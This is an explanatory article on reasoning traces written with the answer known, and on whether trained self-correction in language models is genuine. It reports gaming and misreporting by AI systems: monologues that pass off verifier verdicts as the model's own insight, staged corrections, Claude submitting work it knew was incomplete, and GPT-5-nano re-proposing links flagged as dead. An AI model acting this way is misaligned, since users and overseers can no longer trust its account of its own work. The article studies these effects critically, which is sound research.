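# Reasoning Traces Written With the Answer Known, and Whether Trained Self-Correction Is Genuine

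## What are hindsight-written reasoning traces, and why are models trained on them?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Models learn to write these traces partly by imitating examples, which are usually written by another model. A trace is hindsight-written if its author had the answer or a worked solution while writing it, and answer-blind if its author had only the problem.

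Reasoning traces can contain a mistake, then a phrase such as "wait, that is wrong", then a repair, whether or not the writer knew the answer beforehand. A writer who didn't know it may have really made the mistake and noticed it, but one who did may have added the mistake for effect. Developers train new models on both kinds of trace, and those models then write "wait" too. It is still unclear whether training on staged corrections teaches a model to detect its own errors or only to write as if it had detected them.

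### How a model learns from traces

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by picking one token after another. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For a problem $x$ and a trace made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

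$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token. Two things follow from the formula. All tokens count alike, so a trace with a wrong step and a repair makes the wrong step more probable along with the repair, unless the developer deliberately leaves those tokens out of the sum. And only $x$ and the text enter the loss. What the writer had in view makes no difference to it, except through the words on the page.

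Distillation is fine-tuning in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In some versions the student learns to copy the teacher's token probabilities too. Distillation spread quickly after OpenAI released o1, a model that writes long traces before it answers, in 2024. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) described distillation from o1 as widespread and often undisclosed among groups trying to replicate the model. They found that plain fine-tuning on tens of thousands of samples distilled from o1 was enough for strong results on hard mathematics.

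Teacher models make mistakes, so data makers usually apply a correctness filter that keeps a trace only if its final answer is right. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as sampling traces, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. Checking only the final answer takes little work, but it lets through traces with bad reasoning. On a five-option multiple-choice question, a random guess passes one time in five, regardless of the reasoning before it.

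Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no examples to imitate. The model attempts a problem, and a program or a second model compares its answer with the reference. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from text it has just produced. Fine-tuning on a teacher's stored traces is off-policy, because the teacher produced the text.

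Traces that a model wrote itself are still off-policy for it if its prompt contained the answer. Let $p(r \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces trace $r$ when given only the problem $x$, and $p(r \mid x, y)$ the probability when its prompt also contains the answer $y$. As Lee and colleagues point out, a model in use has to sample from the first distribution, because it won't be given the answer. Traces written with the answer in the prompt come from the second.

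### Why data makers show the writer the answer

Exams have answer keys, and textbooks print solutions at the back, often just the final number. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that expert-verified question-answer pairs are abundant but the derivations between them are scarce. Paying people to write out the derivations is slow and expensive.

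An alternative is to let a model try each problem several times and keep the attempts that pass the filter, but this fails on problems the model almost never solves. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts yield at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.005$, all ten of ten attempts fail about 95 percent of the time. The resulting dataset leans towards easy problems and lacks examples of the hard ones. Showing the model the answer and prompting it once more recovers most of these problems.

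### STaR: the answer as a hint

The classic version of that fix comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". They worked with GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters, and repeated this loop:

1. Show the model a handful of worked examples (ten, for the commonsense questions) and have it write a trace and an answer for every problem in the training set.
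2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, put the right answer into the prompt as a hint and ask for a new trace in the same style. Keep it if it arrives at the answer.
4. Delete the hint from the training copy of the prompt.
5. Fine-tune the original model on both sets of traces, then go back to step 1 with the improved model.

One of Zelikman and colleagues' prompts asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and marks "grocery cart" as the correct answer among five options. The model only has to justify that answer. They called this step, step 3, rationalization, a word now also used for any reasoning written to justify a conclusion already fixed. In step 4, the hindsight-written trace becomes training data, and the student is trained on it "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

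They added the hint because the loop stalled without it. In their analysis, steps 1 and 2 approximate a reinforcement-learning update,

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

in which $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the trace and answer the model produced for problem $x_i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A problem the model always fails contributes exactly zero. The group also tried sampling more adventurously, at a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more frequent), and found this counterproductive. It produced more traces that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's working drifted into meaninglessness.

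The gains from rationalization in 2022 were uneven. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 68.8 percent without hinted traces and 72.5 percent with them, close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On two-digit addition, a single round raised accuracy from under 1 percent to 32 percent. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization rescued only 0.5 percent of the training set, and accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The model in these tests was weak and had a great deal to gain from any usable example. When Lee and colleagues repeated the rescue step with a strong 2025 model, the rescued traces lowered its accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 95.2 to 91.2 percent.

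Bayes' rule helps to explain how the same trick can help or hurt:

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

A writer that followed this rule exactly would produce traces it could also have written without seeing the answer, but those that lead to $y$ would appear more often. Such traces would be reasonable to imitate. However, a real model with the answer in its prompt need not follow this rule. It can write a justification that it would almost never have produced without the answer, or one that persuades only a reader who already knows the answer. Zelikman and colleagues recognized that giving the answer as a hint changes the distribution of traces, and they framed the hinted traces as samples for an off-policy estimate. Their algorithm nonetheless adds these traces to the training set without reweighting them.

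### Recipes for traces that change course

STaR's traces go directly from question to answer. Long traces that backtrack became popular with o1, and people making training data wanted examples of backtracking too.

The simplest way to make such a trace is to join two separate attempts at the same problem. A model attempts the problem several times without seeing the answer, and the data maker uses the answer key to sort the attempts into right and wrong. The data maker then takes a wrong attempt, adds "wait, that is wrong", and appends a right attempt. The mistake is real, because a model made it while trying to solve the problem, but it was detected using the answer key. The right attempt also doesn't respond to the mistake, because the model wrote it without seeing the wrong attempt.

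HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, was trained on traces made with a more careful variant of the splice. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) turned multiple-choice exam questions into 40,000 open questions, each with a single reference answer. For half of them, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a trace and an answer. GPT-4o also served as the verifier, which compared that answer with the reference and returned only true or false. If the result was false, GPT-4o continued the trace using one of four strategies picked at random: explore a new path, backtrack, verify, or correct. After three failed refinements the search restarted, and after three failed searches Chen and colleagues discarded the problem.

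So the writer never had the right answer in its prompt. But the prompt for each new attempt did include a statement that the writer's last conclusion "is false" and the instruction "Your 'Verification' results must align with mine." (It also attributes the verdict to a manual review, though the verifier is automatic.) The text that follows reads like a check that uncovers an error, but the prompt had already fixed the result.

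GPT-4o then rewrites the whole record of the search, including the wrong conclusions and the final right one, as a monologue in the style of "human-like, intuitive natural thinking". The prompt suggests transitions such as "hmm", "oh" and "wait", which are called reflection markers when they signal reconsideration. *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, prints one such record beside its monologue. The patient is a 51-year-old man with a failing heart and an irregular pulse. The first three diagnoses attribute his condition to alcohol, then to poor blood supply to the heart muscle, then to alcohol again, and the verifier rejects all three. The fourth attributes it to a persistently fast heart rhythm, which matches the reference. In the monologue, the first diagnosis leads into "But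 wait — let's pause and re-evaluate this", the return to alcohol into "Not so fast", and the fourth diagnosis into "Yes, I think this is it". The monologue expresses doubt where the verifier returned "false" and confidence where it returned "true", but it leaves out the verifier, so the student is trained on text that presents these verdicts as the narrator's own hunches, which are always right.

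Most of the records contained no failed attempt. In the 2025 version, 62 percent of the training examples had a correct answer on the first try, 19 percent needed one refinement, 12 percent needed two, and 7 percent needed three. All of them were rewritten with the same prompt. In the 62 percent that were correct on the first try, a "wait" may still mark a corrected intermediate step, but it cannot mark a corrected final answer.

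Fine-tuning on these monologues raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on medical tests from 55.4 to 59.8. A second stage of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, raised it to 63.9. Chen and colleagues took their comparisons as evidence for teaching models to refine answers through reflection, and their 2024 preprint described a model able "to recognize its mistakes". The corresponding sentence in the published version mentions only extended and reflective thinking. The gain may have come from writing out more working, since the student trained on monologues wrote an average of 712 tokens per question, while the student trained on the plain first attempts wrote 281.

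Other recipes call for deliberate mistakes. The prompt used to generate the training data in *CAC-CoT* (2025) includes the rule "Start with an intentional incorrect attempt, then reflect and revise the reasoning naturally". It also includes stock phrases for uncertainty and confidence, and an instruction to give up occasionally to simulate unsolved problems. A mistake deliberately inserted into a trace is called a planted error. Experiments are needed to determine whether students can learn anything from planted errors.

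The last family composes reasoning backwards from a finished text. Peng and colleagues define the task as writing a chain of reasoning that leads from a query to a response that is already fixed, which need not be a number. They drew 10,000 queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and paired each with a polished reply for which no reasoning existed. A common precaution is to tell the writer to hide that it has the reply, but they found that this backfires.

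*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) applies the idea to technical writing in general. A model is given a text and prompted to play the expert preparing to write it, thinking aloud with phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?" even though the formula is in the text. The prompt also calls for two or three alternative approaches, followed by the choice that "best aligns with the given text".

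### Two questions about any trace

Sorting these traces into honest and fake ones combines two separate questions: whether the writer had the answer, and whether the mistake was real or staged. STaR's rescued traces come from a writer that had the answer, and they typically contain no mistake. A writer without an answer key can stage a mistake on any problem that is easy enough for it. The splice and the HuatuoGPT search contain real mistakes, but in both, something outside the writer determined where the "wait" should go, so that property should have its own column.

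| Recipe | What the writer had in view | Source of the wrong step | What prompts the "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind sampling | The problem | The writer's own error | The writer's own work so far |
| Hinted rescue (Zelikman and colleagues) | Problem and answer | Usually no wrong step | Usually no "wait" |
| Splice | The problem, in each attempt | The writer's own error | The answer key |
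| Search and rewrite (Chen and colleagues) | In the search, the problem and a verdict on each attempt; in the rewrite, the complete search | The searching model's own error | The verifier, then the rewriting prompt |
| Order to err (*CAC-CoT*) | The order works with or without the answer | Invention | The prompt |
| Backwards from a finished text (Peng and colleagues) | Problem and full response | Invention, if there is one | The prompt, or the writer's habit |

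### The same correction, made and staged

A shop cuts a price by 20 percent and then adds 10 percent tax to the reduced price. The customer pays 66 dollars. What was the original price? The answer is 75 dollars. Both traces below are invented examples of reasoning about this problem.

Trace (a) is answer-blind. The writer has only the problem, and slips:

> A 20 percent discount and a 10 percent tax make 10 percent off overall. So 0.9 times the price is 66, and the price is 73.33. Let me check. 73.33 less 20 percent is 58.67, and adding 10 percent gives 64.53. Wait, that should be 66. The tax applies to the reduced price, so I have to multiply 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. Then 66 / 0.88 = 75. To check, 75 less 20 percent is 60, and adding 10 percent gives 66. The original price was 75 dollars.

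Trace (b) is hindsight-written. The writer has "75" in its prompt, along with an instruction to begin with a wrong attempt:

> The two changes combine to a 10 percent reduction, so the original price is 66 / 0.9 = 73.33. Hmm, let me test that. Taking off 20 percent leaves 58.67, and with tax it comes to 64.53. That isn't 66, so something is wrong. The percentages have different bases, so they don't add. The right factor is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so the original price was 66 / 0.88 = 75 dollars.

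No reader would object if the labels were swapped, because both traces contain the same tempting error and a sound check, and both would pass the correctness filter. A staged correction can include a real check, as (b) does, though a less careful writer might have skipped it and gone straight from 73.33 to "wait", which would look suspicious.

If the writer of (a) had got 75 on its first try, its check would have given 66 and the trace would have ended there. But the writer of (b) was going to correct itself regardless, because its instructions called for a wrong start.

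A single trace cannot show this, but a large collection might. In a collection written using recipe (b), every first attempt is wrong and every "wait" is justified. Answer-blind collections are less regular, but the correctness filter makes them more regular by removing traces in which the writer missed a mistake or a needless "wait" led the writer from a right answer to a wrong one. Even a model trained on genuine mistakes therefore gets few examples of failed checking.

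A student model can learn to predict the "wait" in these traces in two ways. It can learn to compare 64.53 with 66 and reconsider when they differ, or it can learn that in this kind of text a correction follows the first result, and write "wait" there regardless of the numbers. When every first attempt in the traces is wrong, the second method predicts the word as well as the first without any arithmetic.

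## What would count as genuine self-correction?

A student that writes "wait" after checking its result can produce the same text as one that writes "wait" without checking. Telling them apart requires a definition of self-correction, a term that covers at least four abilities: noticing an error, locating it, fixing it, and doing all of this unprompted on one's own work.

A model can have some of these without the rest. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to ask for help, Anthropic's Claude often recognized that it could not complete a task and submitted its work anyway. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, had a tool that flagged dead links in its citations, so it did not have to recognize them itself. It called the tool and then proposed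 the flagged links again, in some cases through 14 rounds.

### Recognizing an error

A test of whether a model recognizes its errors has to include right steps as well as wrong ones. A model that writes "wait" after 30 percent of its wrong steps and 30 percent of its right steps interrupts many mistakes without detecting them, because it is just as likely to interrupt a right step. If it writes "wait" after 60 percent of wrong steps and 10 percent of right ones, it does detect errors.

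Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, measures the difference. Let $H$ be the hit rate (the share of wrong steps that get a "wait"), $F$ the false-alarm rate (the share of right steps that get one), and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, uses the standard formulas:

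$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for a model that cannot tell wrong steps from right ones. The higher the criterion, $c$, the less often the model writes "wait" overall. The models and rates in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that 10 percent of steps are wrong.

| Invented model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Share of "waits" that follow a wrong step |
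|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 | 10% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 10% |

Models A and B are about equally reluctant to interrupt themselves and differ only in sensitivity. Model C interrupts 90 percent of its mistakes, but it is no better than A at telling wrong steps from right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing people who check AI output, warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious. A model that can detect its errors may still raise many false alarms. In 1,000 steps, Model B writes "wait" after 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so 90 of its 150 interruptions are false alarms.

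Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three older models judge their own wrong solutions to word problems. GPT-3.5 called 81.5 percent of them incorrect and Claude 3 Haiku only 10.1 percent, which Li treats as an eightfold difference in detection. But the score covers only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have been more inclined to answer "incorrect" whether or not a solution was wrong.

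In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) showed five models their own earlier answers and let them revise. The models could recognize errors on a four-option mathematics test, where they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They could barely do so when guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, where the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

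### Locating and repairing it

Researchers can test whether a model can locate an error by giving it a solution whose first wrong step is known and asking it to name that step. A model that writes "wait" late may have failed to locate the error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a trace format in which an error-detection step refers to the step just before it, and a corrected step then replaces the faulty one. In this format, a model that notices an error too late flags the wrong step.

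Li asked models to locate their errors, then gave them those locations as hints. With the hints, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8 to 15.5 percent and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29.1 to 12.8 percent. Li reports in the abstract that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek went from 5 corrections out of 30 to 8. Because the hints were the models' own guesses, the drop could be due to wrong locations rather than bad repairs.

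Repair is easier to isolate. Researchers can tell a model that its answer is wrong without giving the right one, then see whether the model finds it. Tao and colleagues did this on the mathematics test, where a model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three will be right 33.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3 percent of its errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 percent, and GPT-4o 33.4 percent. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17 percent, which is worse than guessing. If a question has only two options, a model can correct every error just by switching its answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) raises this problem for any test in which a model is told it was wrong.

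### Unprompted, on its own errors

All of these tests prompt the model to reconsider. In Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, the model had to start by itself. Tsui placed the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. If $P_{\text{user}}$ and $P_{\text{own}}$ are the rates at which it then reached the right answer, the "blind spot" is

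$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

The self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models that had not been trained for long reasoning. Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so these models could often correct the error but didn't start to on their own.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar gap even when they asked for an audit. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected a wrong arithmetic claim in its own thoughts, but it rejected 86.7 percent of the same claims when they also appeared in a memory note. The score counts only errors that the model names, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The gap was smaller in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which was trained for reasoning. It rejected 76.7 percent of the claims in its own thoughts, and relabelling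 them made no significant difference.

These errors were planted, though, and a model that would never write "1 + 1 is 3" isn't being tested on its own mistake. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and not corrected. When these were presented as someone else's, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. A model's real errors tend to come from things it gets wrong in anyone's work, including its own, so planted errors make self-correction look easier to elicit than it is.

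### Rival standards

By a functional standard, self-correction is genuine if the model corrects itself when it makes errors and its answers improve as a result, regardless of what happens inside it. A causal standard also requires that the model correct itself because something in it registered the error. By this standard, the "wait" in the shop trace should disappear if someone edits the trace so that the check comes out at 66. A "wait" should also disappear if an experimenter suppresses the internal error signal behind it.

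Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10.1 percent of its wrong solutions as incorrect, yet when Li asked it to verify and correct them, it fixed 29.1 percent. Those fixes count as genuine self-correction under the functional standard, provided the model leaves its right answers alone. They probably don't count under the causal standard, since the model seems to have solved the problems again without noticing what was wrong.

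Users mostly care whether answers improve, and teachers judge students' checking without looking inside their heads. Both points favour the functional standard, but passing a test shows only that a model can correct the kinds of error in that test. A model that writes "wait" whenever someone adds percentages would do well on a set of shop problems and fail elsewhere. A causal account would let us predict that failure, but it is much harder to establish. Tsui found a direction in two models' internal activity that separates their own text from the user's, and shifting the activity along that direction triggered corrections. This is causal evidence about whose text the model treats as wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model has a signal for wrongness itself.

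In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning or thinking. They also criticize DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment" in its R1 model. They argue that when a person says "aha", something has changed in that person's mind, whereas the only change after a model writes "aha" is that its context has one more token.

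Their main evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Some learned from records of a search algorithm solving each maze. Others learned from records swapped between mazes, so each was paired with the wrong maze, and these models did about as well as the first ones or better. The group also found that showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate text raises accuracy and that parts of it may be interpretable, but they deny that it must be interpretable or that readers can rely on it. The maze result supports them because it shows that a trace can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Their argument about "aha" is weaker because the network computes the word's probability from everything written so far, and that computation may or may not include a comparison of 64.53 with 66. Researchers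 can measure whether the token "wait" follows wrong steps more often than right ones without calling it "reflection".

### Why a copied habit can be a real ability

Children learn to check a division by multiplying back because a teacher has them copy the routine, which catches mistakes even if they don't yet see why it works. In the shop problem, the routine is to apply the discount and the tax to the proposed price. This puts 64.53 in the trace, where the model can compare it with 66 as it picks its next words. A model that copied this routine from staged corrections would have learned to check. The habit fails to be genuine self-correction only if the model copies the announcement without the comparison, or makes the comparison and ignores the result.

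*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, accepts that the copied form can produce real corrections, but only when something concrete supports it, such as a tool result, a verifier or a retrieved fact. That seems too strict, because a calculation the model carries out itself can also reveal a mistake.

### Gains and losses

Reconsidering can spoil right answers. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the wrong-to-right rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and $h$ the right-to-wrong rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). The net gain in accuracy is

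$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates in 29 open models. Two results show how much depends on $a$. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong-to-right rate | 35.0% (381 of 1,089) | 35.0% (122 of 349) |
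| Right-to-wrong rate | 19.1% (44 of 230) | 5.4% (159 of 2,921) |
| Net gain | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

For the smaller model, the change in accuracy is $0.826 \times 0.350 - 0.174 \times 0.191 \approx 0.255$. The larger model repaired the same share of its mistakes ($r$) and spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers ($h$), but its accuracy still fell because it had few mistakes to repair. A model that is right 95 percent of the time gains from revising only if $r$ is more than 19 times $h$.

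### How evaluations mislead

A large gain can also come from a poor first attempt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran a constrained-writing task on which self-correction had looked successful. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

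They found a more serious flaw in experiments that used an answer key to decide when to stop. If the model stops as soon as it is right, $h$ is zero by design and revision can never do harm. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1 percent after one round of self-correction. Random guessing would have produced most of the rise to 89.7 percent. The questions have five options and the model had two more tries, so guessing without repeating an option would have fixed half the errors and reached 87.9 percent.

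*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier study in which models corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback they had been prompted to write. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning.

Many evaluations also credit self-correction for gains that a fresh attempt would have achieved. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small code models up to eight retries on programs that failed their tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 56.6 to 68.8 percent when it was given the failed program and the test output, but it reached 74.9 percent when Verma repeated only the original prompt. Models given their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The two methods tied at seven billion parameters.

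### Eight models revise their own test items

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, October 2025) shows how a plain retry changes how we should interpret a gain. In the study, eight leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models were not allowed to copy existing items.

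Three language models graded the items, and one failing grade was enough to reject an item. The model that submitted a rejected item then had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again. The pass rate rose from 23 to 44 percent. Of the second attempts that failed, 85.4 percent failed in the same way as before, compared with 74.7 percent expected by chance. In one case, o4-mini wrongly concluded that a riddle about lily pads was not in the test and submitted it, then did the same on its second attempt.

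The graders, not the model, identified the failures, and items that had passed stayed passed. The study therefore tests whether the model can repair identified failures and, like the experiments Huang and colleagues criticized, could not have shown results getting worse. A plain retry with no advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. The third, an explanation of the failure, did somewhat better. Most of the improvement seems to come from having a second try. The repeats are weaker evidence than they first appear, since chance alone would have produced most of them.

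Newer models give mixed results. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent on their mathematics test after reconsidering. They also compared their five older models' revisions with fresh answers. They report no significant gain anywhere, but their own results include a significant gain for Claude 3.5, which rose from 53.0 to 54.8 percent on questions about the order of events. They explain the lack of improvement by saying that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. This overlooks problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, where a model can learn something just by checking.

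*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a problem, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent on its second pass, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 11.0 to 13.5 percent, but it lost more than three-quarters of the answers it had right at first. The study had no fresh-attempt control. A fresh attempt could easily explain the multiple-choice result, since the model kept so few of its right answers. It explains the formula result less well, because a model that fails a quarter of these formulas would probably have got a few of its right answers wrong by starting over.

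## How does knowing the answer change the reasoning that gets written?

Papers often use $p(r \mid x, y)$ both for traces that a model wrote unaided and that passed the correctness filter, and for traces that it wrote with the answer in its prompt. Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of the first kind, but not necessarily of the second.

### Filtering by the answer and writing from it

The solver writes trace $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and the trace then leads to the right answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, r)$. The filter keeps $r$ only when both happen, so the share of $r$ among the kept traces is the product of these probabilities divided by the solver's overall success rate, $p(y \mid x)$. This is Bayes' rule again, so filtering samples from the exact posterior, which is the distribution of the solver's own traces given that they succeeded. Because $p(y \mid x, r)$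 is at most 1, filtering can make a trace at most $1/p(y \mid x)$ times as common.

Take an invented problem that the solver can attack by two methods:

| Method | How often the solver tries it | How often it then succeeds | Share of all attempts that use it and succeed | Share of kept traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 27% | 66% |

The solver succeeds 41 percent of the time. Filtering shifts the mix towards B, but a third of the kept traces still use A, because A sometimes works. Suppose the same model, when given the answer, always goes straight to B. All its traces are correct, but none of them now shows a solver starting with A and still reaching the right answer.

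In this example, that might not matter. A student that copied the filtered mix would succeed 66 percent of the time, and one that always used B would succeed 90 percent of the time. The prompted writer does harm only if its choices depend on the answer in a way the student cannot reproduce. In the shop problem, a customer pays 66 dollars after a 20 percent discount and a 10 percent tax. A writer with the answer, 75, in its prompt could begin, "Suppose the price was 75 dollars," then take off the discount, add the tax, arrive at 66 and stop. Each line is true, and the trace passes the correctness filter. A solver without the answer that started by guessing a whole-dollar price from 66 to 100 would pick 75 once in 35 tries on average.

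From here on, $p(r \mid x, y)$ means only the exact posterior, and $h(r \mid x, y)$ means the distribution of traces from a writer with the answer in its prompt. Bayes' rule doesn't connect $h$ to $p(r \mid x)$, because a language model's probabilities depend on the order of the text. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, use one prompt that asks for reasoning and then an answer, and another that puts the answer first. The model's probabilities for the two orders need not agree. *Amortizing* methods train a model to close that gap, and *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) points out that prompting for a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to sample the posterior accurately.

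The distinction matters for a theorem that people use to justify hindsight. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, define the utility of a trace as $s(r) = p(y \mid x, r)$, its chance of leading to the right answer. If $\mu$ is the average utility of the solver's traces, then the average under the posterior is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(r \mid x, y)}[s(r)] = \mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu} \geq \mu.$$

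For methods A and B, this gives $0.41 + 0.103/0.41 \approx 0.66$, the success rate of the student that copied the filtered mix. The theorem is correct for filtered traces, but Lin and colleagues apply it to a model that has read the answer, where it isn't guaranteed to hold.

They also have direct evidence from 50 hard questions that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed to answer in eight attempts each. When given the answers, the model wrote reasoning for more than half of the questions that GPT-5, acting as judge, found coherent and free of any sign that the writer knew the answer. One question asked which renewable energy source runs closest to its full capacity. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power and assumed that water is always flowing. Given "geothermal", it noted that hydroelectric output varies with place and season, which is useful knowledge it already had but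 had not applied. But the judge assessed only whether the reasoning held together, as the guess of 75 dollars also does, and not whether the model could have found that reasoning from the question.

Exact filtering preserves real corrections but can make them rarer. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) generalizes the theorem to any desirable property of a trace, provided that traces with more of the property are no less likely to be correct. Corrections may well violate that condition, since a solver mostly corrects itself when it is struggling. Suppose 40 percent of attempts contain a slip that the solver notices, and half of those succeed, while 90 percent of the others do. Only 27 percent of the kept traces then contain a correction.

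### The trace as a hidden variable

Statistics provides the best case for using known answers. A developer wants to raise $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of a right answer averaged over every trace the model might write. The dataset contains $x$ and $y$ but not $r$, so the trace is a hidden variable, something that affects the data but that nobody recorded. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), the answer can be read directly off the trace, and the gradient is

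$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid x, y)}\left[\nabla \log p(r \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is ordinary fine-tuning on traces drawn from the posterior. So training a model to imitate these traces, without the answer in its prompt, is exactly the update that makes right answers more probable. The logarithm also matters for hard problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, show that fine-tuning on filtered samples weights each problem by the model's accuracy on it, so a problem the model solves 80 percent of the time counts 80 times as much as one it solves 1 percent of the time. The logarithm removes this weight from the gradient above.

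What's missing is a supply of posterior samples for problems the model rarely solves. Phan and colleagues obtain them with an algorithm called TRICE, which uses hinted traces only as a starting point:

1. For each problem, store one trace from a writer that may have seen the answer.
2. When the problem comes up in training, have the current model write a new trace without the answer.
3. If the new trace is correct, replace the stored one with it. Otherwise, keep the old one.
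4. Fine-tune on the stored trace if it is correct, and return to step 2.

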